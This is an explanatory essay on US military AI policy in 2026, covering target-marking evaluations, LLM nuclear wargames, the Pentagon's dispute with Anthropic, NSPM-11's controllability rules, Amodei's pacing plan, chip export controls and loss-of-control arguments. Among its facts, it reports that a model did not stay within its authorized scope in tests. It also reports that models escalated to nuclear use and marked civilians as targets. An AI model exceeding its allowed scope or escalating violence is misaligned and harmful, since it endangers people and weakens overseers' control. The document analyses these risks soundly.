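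Delays in fielding equipment also kill people. In February 2005, Marines in western Iraq urgently asked for 1,169 armored trucks with hulls shaped to deflect the blast of roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not buy such trucks in large numbers until 2007, while troops kept dying in lighter vehicles. Officials have a reason to be more cautious than the troops would want, because they can expect an inquiry if they approve a faulty system, but deaths from a late one can rarely be traced to one person's decision.

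Hegseth tried to correct that bias in a memorandum on counter-drone systems he signed on September 28. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Approvers can grant interim permission when testing suggests the risk is low or manageable. Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" in November (Vincent, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026). He also announced a four-star command for autonomous warfare, which is meant to address an acquisition system that lags behind technology (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026).

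The counter-drone rules are easier to defend than the January sentence because they call for a comparison in each case. When a drone jammer fails, the failure is visible and local, and engineers can fix it. The same is true of errors in supply or maintenance. But in January, Hegseth applied a single ranking of risks to everything from office software to strikes.

### Unreliable models and hurried operators

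Evidence from November 2026 suggests how a commercial model might fail at choosing targets. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of the evaluation firm Vals AI showed models computer-generated battlefield scenes from the viewpoints of three kinds of drone and asked them to draw boxes around military targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 percent of its responses. In some scenes it also marked ambulances and medical staff, and in one it marked 14 separate civilians. Models from several companies marked surrendering soldiers.

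The researchers also tested the models on satellite images of Minab, an Iranian town with a school next to a military site. US missiles reportedly hit the school on February 28, 2026, and more than 150 people died, most of them schoolchildren. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69 percent of responses, twice the rate of any other company's model, while OpenAI's three models never marked it. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and promised further safeguards.

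This is strong evidence that a general-purpose model can make terrible mistakes and that similar products differ widely, but it is not evidence about what caused the real strike. The Pentagon could also reply that it would tune and test a model before using it this way, and that the model should be compared with tired human analysts working at the same speed. Both points are fair but depend on the kind of testing that Hegseth treats as an obstacle in his memorandum. His 30-day rule also leaves little time for that testing. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked a target in 6 percent of its satellite responses, compared with 92 percent for Opus 5.5, so results from one version may be a poor guide to the next.

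The usual safeguard, having a person check the machine's advice, fails when that person has seconds to decide and good reason to trust the machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, later found that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software.

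Advocates of speed can answer that troops need more practice with AI, which early fielding gives them. Some evidence for this comes from a 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. Overreliance was greatest among people who knew a little about AI and leveled off among those who knew more. That is a good reason to give troops AI early in training, but it doesn't show that they should first use it in combat.

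Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but that humans must be confident it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered" (AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026)).

### Escalation and nuclear command

Faster systems could also turn a crisis into a war. If each side's AI recommends action within seconds, leaders have less time to discover that a radar track was false or that the other side was bluffing.

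In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, sent a public signal and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear attack was rare, but no model chose to surrender or give way. At most, a losing model temporarily reduced its level of violence.

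Those numbers should not be read as a forecast, because the models were playing a game in which nobody could die, and giving players a ladder of nuclear options encourages them to escalate. Payne's games also had no human players for comparison. In a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, 214 national security experts worked in teams to handle a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated the same teams. Humans and models broadly agreed on strategy but differed significantly in the actions they chose. The models also barely changed their behavior when told that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths". An officer who asked such a model how an unusual opponent would react might therefore get a confident answer that describes an average opponent instead.

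No government proposes to let a chatbot launch nuclear weapons. The Biden administration committed in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision on nuclear use, and Biden and Xi affirmed human control over that decision in 2024. Hegseth's unclassified memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Advice is the harder problem, because a model that summarizes warning data or ranks possible responses can influence the decision even though a human makes it.

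Supporters of AI in early warning reply that better analysis could catch false alarms and give a president more time. That would require the analysis to be reliable under attack, and there are almost no combat data to check whether it is. The argument for learning through use fails here because nobody could try again after a failure, and waiting another year would do little harm by comparison.

### Anthropic's limits and the government's response

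Hegseth's January memorandum gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's Claude was already running in classified military systems. US forces reportedly used it in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Al Jazeera, cited in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

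Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events described in a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and gave the company three days to accept a term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on February 26.

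Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Three days later his chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The military still kept using Anthropic's models in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

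Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. One law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system, while the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the courts reached different results largely because of this difference in wording.

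On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government under the first law. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by acting out of a desire to make a "public example" of Anthropic. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, points out that her order still left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. The department was doing so anyway, and by September 11 it was ready to move all its classified AI work to other models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

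Two weeks later, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government under the second law (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The department had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms. Officials feared that troops could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. The majority found that fear reasonable and held that the law does not require a hostile motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law does require such a motive.

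The ruling reaches well beyond contract terms. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every developer trains its models and most update their products, so the reasoning could apply to any company whose model sometimes refuses a task.

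On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request and claimed that the company's position strengthens the American lead in AI (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). A Trump-aligned think tank backed the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's warnings about frontier AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

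The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Judge Lin's injunction still blocked the broader designation. The exclusion under the 2018 law stood, so the department could order contractors in writing to remove Claude from their military work.

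The Pentagon's concern about reliability is serious, because a commander can't plan around a tool that may refuse an order halfway through an operation. But the usual solution is to buy a different tool, and the department did that within months. Its conduct is also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's January instruction that commanders tolerate imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. The department then spent much of 2026 removing a leading model from its systems, partly because the model's refusals did not match what the military wanted.

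The dispute may also have widened. Michael told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, which goes well beyond the two prohibitions of February. He may have been referring to rules Anthropic announced on October 8, which bar customers from using Claude to build software for targeting or fire control.

OpenAI still works with the Pentagon under limits that sound similar. It says its contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions" (Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). If that is accurate, the Pentagon can accept such limits in some form, and its dispute with Anthropic was at least partly about who has final authority to interpret them.

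### Trump's memorandum of June 2026

While the lawsuits were under way, Trump set a policy for all the national security agencies. He signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, and it replaced Biden's memorandum of 2024. Agencies must get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay" and buy from several vendors, so that they don't depend on one. They must also assure that every system they adopt has four properties by design:

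- Reliability: it does what its users require, without failing, in the conditions they specify.
- Robustness: it keeps performing as circumstances change, including outside the conditions it was built for.
- Steerability: people can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues the objectives they set.
- Controllability: people can monitor what it does and correct it when necessary.

Five months after Hegseth ranked alignment below speed, Trump required steerability, which is close to what researchers call alignment. But he set no minimum level for any of the four properties. Officials had until early October to propose standard testing methods, and the requirement's effect depends largely on whether a poor test result can delay a deployment. Current models would have trouble meeting a strict version of the standard, since their developers cannot yet reliably shape or explain their internal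 behavior.

The memorandum also directly addresses the Anthropic dispute. It requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, but the head of the agency must report these to two of the president's assistants.

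The ban on remote shutdown protects troops from a supplier that changes its mind during a war, but it also removes a possible safeguard. If a developer discovered that a deployed model had a dangerous hidden goal, it could not switch off or repair the model until officials agreed. Keeping models controllable under the memorandum therefore depends on the government noticing such problems and acting quickly.

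### Who decides what the military may do with AI

Commentators disagreed about whether the memorandum's safeguards would have any force. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of "lip service" to civil liberties. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomes the updated policies and the plans to hire technical staff.

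Two former officials assess the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon and co-wrote the aircraft study, thinks it continues more of Biden's policy than it changes, especially in making human commanders accountable. He doubts that people will trust this White House to apply the rules. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum does not settle the central question of whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress has the authority to set the limits on military use.

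In practice, the executive branch sets most of the rules for autonomous weapons. No federal statute bans fully autonomous ones. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, in which the Department of War requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that weapons be shown to work under realistic conditions. The department can rewrite its own directive, and Trump ordered an update by September 3. A contract that allows "any lawful use" therefore allows more whenever the Pentagon loosens its rules. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

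Nguyen wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law, including the revised weapons rules and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. Congress has begun with procedural measures, as both armed services committees put provisions on AI governance and oversight teams into their versions of the 2026 defense bill, according to INSS's *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*. Without a statute on how the military may use AI, a company that objects to a particular use can still refuse to sell, but since the September ruling it may also lose the business of every military contractor if it does.

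## The case for keeping a lead and spending it on safety

Anthropic, which the Pentagon excluded after the company refused to drop its limits on military use, is also among the firmest supporters of an American lead over China. Its executives think democracies should stay ahead, chiefly by denying their rivals advanced chips, and use the time they gain to make AI systems safe. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead on safety and still be first. If the two countries were level, he said, the United States would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate.

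Amodei said in the same interview that a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, and that export controls hold the rival back. He differs here from people who simply want to race, because slowing the rival creates time for safety work that speeding up would use. Aschenbrenner also wanted to spend part of a lead on safety, but he expected to do so in the middle of an intelligence explosion, whereas Amodei now wants to start before one is fully under way.

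### What Amodei proposed

In We Must Pace the Frontier, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that since roughly the summer of 2026, AI systems have been doing more of the work of building their successors, and progress has sped up. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could cause a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He sees unreleased models, but he does not show how he reached this judgment.

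He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability would greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it to advance alignment. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, from a group such as the testing organization METR, the kind of continuous access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators.
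2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, so they would need the government's help. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that Amodei wants a waiver.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause.

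In his November sequel, Amodei turned much of this into an outline for legislation. The legislation would cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a general pace for frontier AI development, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human involvement.

The plan also limits how far American companies should slow. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei's condition that any slowdown be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei expects that if American companies slowed further, Chinese projects would pull ahead and take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even without an accident, he argues, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for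 example with AI-driven drones. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that Chinese developers care less about alignment, and that OpenAI's incidents are weak evidence that American companies are careful to prevent alignment failures.

Amodei wants to lengthen the lead over China because it limits how much time can be spent on safety. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asks Washington to block sales to China of powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and the remote use of data centers outside China. He also wants tighter security at American laboratories and action against unauthorized distillation.

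Training a model on a rival's outputs in this way is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently, and it doesn't require stealing any files. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. KPBS reports that in September the FBI and two other American agencies called such efforts by Chinese developers "aggressive, malicious", and China's Commerce Ministry answered that many AI companies use distillation. Shultz considers distillation a commercial concern rather than a threat to national security. But if the time available for safety work depends on the American lead, distillation also affects safety, because it lets Chinese developers use every American release to catch up.

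The New Indian Express complains that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Those aims are compatible as long as export controls delay China by more than pacing delays the United States. They conflict in diplomacy, because Beijing sees the controls as containment and Amodei's third step requires its cooperation. Amodei called the possibility that China does not slow down his "toughest dilemma". To deal with it, the law professor Peter Salib proposes using the threat of trade restrictions to bargain for a mutual deal, arguing in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept one that leaves it permanently second. Amodei, by contrast, wrote in November that the United States should keep export controls in place while it negotiates.

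### What safety rules cost

How much safety a lead can buy depends on the price. In late 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the safety rules then under discussion were far too cheap to decide the race. He set out his estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*:

1. The United States has about ten times as much compute as China, which is worth one to two years of progress.
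2. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company might pay $25 million to do the same work itself.
3. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add a thousandth at most.
4. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would matter more than the direct expense. They suggested 1 percent of training costs in all.
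5. The next round of rules, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips, might add another 1 percent.
6. An American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could now train one about 9.8 times as large.

By Alexander's own conversion of compute into time, the drop from 10 to 9.8 shortens the lead by three to six days.

Alexander compared this with the effect of chip sales, using projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. In 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China if smuggling stopped, but only 10 times if it continued at its usual rate. Selling China one of Nvidia's newest designs would cut the ratio to about two. If that ratio lasted, the same conversion would shrink a lead of one to two years to about four to seven months. He therefore found it odd that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser,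 opposed safety rules while working to loosen chip controls.

Safety rules might even lengthen the lead. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and Chinese spies are among the likely thieves. Location tracking would help officials find smuggled chips. Alexander also thinks a small disaster could provoke much harsher regulation, so cheap rules that make such a disaster less likely may save the industry time.

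Alexander's estimate fits the laws he was discussing, which mostly require companies to publish safety policies, run tests and report dangers. It does not cover the extra year or two that Amodei asked for a year later, which is as long as the entire lead in Alexander's first step. Alexander admits that rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially may come one day, and notes that most advocates of a pause want China to pause as well.

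Money is also a poor measure of delay. A cheap test that holds back a model for a month still uses up a month of the lead. The 1 percent figure is supposed to include delay, but it comes from a few private conversations. Alexander concedes that ten rules costing 10 percent each might change the outcome of a close race. If those costs compounded, they would multiply the price of training by about 2.6 and cut a tenfold advantage to less than fourfold. That loss is no longer trivial, though it is still smaller than the one he expects from chip sales.

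### How large the lead is

Alexander inferred a lead of one to two years from compute. Researchers who compare the models themselves usually find a shorter lead. The main measurements come from the research institute Epoch AI, the UK AI Security Institute and Stanford University's AI Index. Anthropic's paper on competition with China compares chip output instead, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

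| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models and best models of any kind | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Best Chinese and best American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open-weight models and the frontier on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Stanford AI Index, 2026 | Best American and Chinese models, as rated by users | 2.7 percent |
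| Astral Codex Ten | Total American and Chinese compute | 10 times |
| The Decoder | Compute from Huawei's chips in 2026 as a share of Nvidia's | 4 percent |

Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long after the leader another model reached the same score. Its two results differ partly because not all open-weight models are Chinese. Meta's Llama models, which are American, were among the best open-weight models in 2023 and 2024, when Chinese developers were further behind. The British institute runs its own cyber tests, which measure a dangerous ability more directly than a general index does.

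The Stanford figure comes from a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The best models score about 1,500 points, so a 2.7 percent gap is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the American model in roughly 56 of 100 comparisons. This shows that the two models are close on ordinary requests, but it is weak evidence of whether either could carry out a month of research or break into a guarded network.

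The American lead looks largest when measured by compute because compute is an input. Several competing laboratories and a huge number of customers share American companies' chips, so no single model benefits from the whole national advantage. Chinese developers also learn from published research and distillation. By Alexander's conversion, a seven-month lag would correspond to only a two- to fourfold compute advantage. Either his conversion is too generous or Chinese developers make up much of their shortage in other ways.

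Comparisons of models leave out those that companies have not released. A laboratory may use a model internally for months, and if that model speeds up research, outsiders can't see the lead that matters most. The comparisons also don't show what a country does with its models. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, an Anthropic executive, distinguishes the race to the frontier from the races to spread AI around the world and to adopt it in the economy and the military. A country can be ahead in one and behind in another. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, adds that AI-driven drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and trained units, so a better model does not by itself bring military superiority.

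Uncertainty about the length of the lead is a practical problem for Amodei, because that length determines how much companies may slow down. Somebody would have to measure the lead, but the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Developers would also have a reason to favor a low estimate of the lead whenever they wanted to release something.

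Published measurements put the lead over China at three to seven months, which is shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Democracies could slow down by a few months before using up the lead, and a prudent government would keep some of it in reserve. The rest of the extra time would require a longer lead or China's agreement to slow down as well.

### How chip controls work, and how well

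The Commerce Department requires a license to export AI chips above a set performance level to China. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including the Nvidia chips made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Other rules restrict the sale of chipmaking machines, and the Netherlands and Japan have similar restrictions. The Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, has never shipped one to China.

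The official purposes of the 2022 US controls on chip exports to China were mostly military, but according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, part of the motive was fear that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Nvidia soon designed chips just below the limits, and officials tightened the rules a year later to cover those chips. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20, which the US government stopped it from selling to China in April 2025 and permitted again that summer.

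There is good evidence that the controls restrict how many chips China has. Chhabra told senators that China lags meaningfully only in compute, because it cannot make AI chips at the scale frontier AI requires. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Chinese companies have also gone to considerable trouble to smuggle Nvidia chips or rent them abroad, which they would have little reason to do if domestic chips were good enough and plentiful.

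It is less clear whether the shortage makes Chinese models much worse. When DeepSeek came close to American models at lower cost in January 2025, many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the cost of a given level of ability was falling quickly everywhere and that DeepSeek was roughly on the trend. He argued that companies usually spend such savings on training a stronger model, so whoever has more chips still gets further. This is a sound reply to the claim that chips no longer matter, but Chinese models have since stayed within months of the frontier. Nobody knows how far behind they would be without the controls.

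The number of chips may matter more as AI takes over research. A laboratory with ten times the compute of its rival can run about ten times as many copies of an AI researcher, even if the rival's model is equally good. Its progress would be less than ten times as fast, because the copies would duplicate some work and wait for the same large experiments. But its advantage could still grow at the stage when Amodei most wants time.

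Critics think the controls do more harm than good. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames them partly on a belief that governments can steer AI through compute and on a zero-sum view of the race. Controls also give China a stronger reason to develop its own chips. Alexander replies that China would do that anyway, as it has with other technologies it first bought from abroad. But he expects China to compete seriously on compute by about 2035 and perhaps to overtake the United States. If he is right, controls can preserve the American lead in compute for about a decade at most.

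The United States has not applied the policy consistently. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 is older than Nvidia's best chips but has about six times the processing power of the H20. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department reviews each application, requires independent testing and caps shipments to China at half what the company sells in the United States. Supporters hope licensed sales will keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei.

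So far the sales have been a poor test of either hope. Chinese officials at first held up the imports, and in August 2026 Nvidia still assumed no revenue from Chinese data centers in its next quarter, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). If large shipments begin, how much they shorten the lead will depend mostly on their volume. While supply is short, each chip sent to China also leaves one fewer for American laboratories.

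The original rules governed where a chip went rather than who used it, which left an obvious gap for remote access. The Commerce Department's rule of November 17, 2026, is meant to close that gap. Amodei had asked for something similar two months earlier. The rule's success will depend on whether cloud providers can identify the real customer behind a chain of resellers. Enforcement has been weak even for physical chips. Alexander put the relevant agency's spending on them at about $50 million a year, and experts told him that was too little.

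Tighter chip export controls would work slowly. China keeps the chips it already has, and a shipment it loses this winter mostly affects models it would have trained over the next year or two. Amodei fears a dangerous AI swarm sooner than that. Controls could allow for caution later in the decade, but the caution he wants immediately would have to use up some of the existing lead.

### Whether anyone would spend the lead

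Many people who accept the argument in principle doubt that companies would spend a lead on safety. A laboratory that is ahead can slow down, but it can also use its advantage to attract more money and customers and go faster. Amodei admits in his November essay that being the leading company "also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads others to pursue it too. He doubts that its safety practices are good enough to make up for this.

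Amodei argues that a leader can start a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people do this. Such requests may well spread practices that cost little and help with hiring. They are less likely to persuade companies to accept a long delay, which costs revenue and may drive away researchers who want to build the strongest models.

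Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei called for limits, Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Limits on everyone could preserve its position, but they would also stop it from using its momentum. A company that cared only about profit would also have little reason to let outside evaluators watch its training.

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up time in 2026. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, as *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. The paused training was reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on models meant for release. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and spent several weeks without its riskier training environments, according to its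 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal.

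These pauses show that companies can delay despite competition. American models were still ahead at the end of September, and a two-week pause uses only about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead. But the companies were reacting to incidents they could not ignore, while government and the press were watching them closely. That is different from setting aside six months in advance to study a danger that has not yet caused an incident.

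The same companies also kept releasing new models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after it classed the model as its first with "critical" cyber abilities, though it restricted the most dangerous functions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and the model ranked first on the intelligence index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Pacing as Amodei defines it allows new releases, so this is consistent with his position, but it shows that pacing rules out little until someone sets a numerical limit.

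In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change follows from the view that only a developer in the lead is in a position to be careful. But it makes what remains of the pledge weakest in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. In Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, democracies avoid a close race by tightening chip controls and stopping distillation, but also by adopting AI faster.

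Most of the competitive pressure on an American laboratory comes from other American laboratories. The United States may be seven months ahead of China while Anthropic is only weeks ahead of OpenAI, so no company can use the national lead alone. One that paused for six months would lose customers to its American rivals long before a Chinese model caught up. Amodei's second step is meant to solve this by having the companies slow down together, so he wants an antitrust waiver and, since November, has also wanted a law that sets the pace for all of them.

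## The case for slowing down together

Amodei would let American companies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. People who want both countries to slow down reply that reaching superintelligence first would not protect a country from losing control of it. They treat loss of control as a national security threat in its own right, because a system that escaped its makers and could defeat armies would threaten the country that built it as much as its rival.

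A country can make itself safer from most military threats by building better weapons, such as tanks to counter enemy tanks, at least until the enemy responds. But hurrying to build AI makes a country that fears losing control of it less safe, because the accident could happen in its own laboratories. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the political scientist Nathan Sears, who reasoned that a threat to humanity's survival also threatens every state's, since no state can exist without people.

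### How the reasons for racing count against it

Katzke and Futerman do not try to show that superintelligence is near or that its builders would probably lose control of it. They accept what supporters of racing believe and ask what else follows:

1. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage.
2. It also makes sense only if governments put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.
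3. If both are true, a nuclear power would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project succeeded.
4. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would be catastrophic for its own makers if they lost control of it.
5. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over others. An American victory could then end American democracy.
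6. A state that accepts the first two claims should therefore prefer that nobody race.

In the third step, they look for ways to race without a serious risk of war and find three. China might not realize what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. The United States might hide its project, but data centers that large are hard to conceal, as is their power use. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Espionage creates a similar problem, because if China can steal American research, the United States loses its lead, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

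If the first premise is true, loss of control is also more likely. Rivals will have strong AI of their own, so the leader gains a decisive advantage only if its systems improve very quickly. Engineers would then have little time to test whether the methods that controlled one system still work on a far stronger one.

This is a strong argument against Aschenbrenner, who holds both premises. It is much weaker against people who want speed for exports, productivity or better drones, since their case doesn't depend on the first premise. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

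The last step also depends on what governments want. A state that cares mainly about survival would rather keep the present balance than take a 10 percent risk of extinction to dominate everyone else, but a state that wants supremacy for its own sake might take that risk.

### Being overtaken, going to war and losing control

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify three dangers for a country that races: it may lose, since a race has at most one winner; it may start a war; or it may build something that nobody can control. The first two are familiar from past arms races. The researchers think it crucial that policymakers also recognize loss of control, because it is less familiar and could be far worse. They also warn that an American effort to win could push China into a race it has not yet entered, which the United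 States might then lose.

In their account, war might start through miscalculation or automation more than through a deliberate attack. Nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles, so each government may overestimate its own strength and expect to win a confrontation. A race would also speed up the automation of warfare. A weaker state that feared losing its nuclear forces in a first strike might even let machines make launch decisions, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

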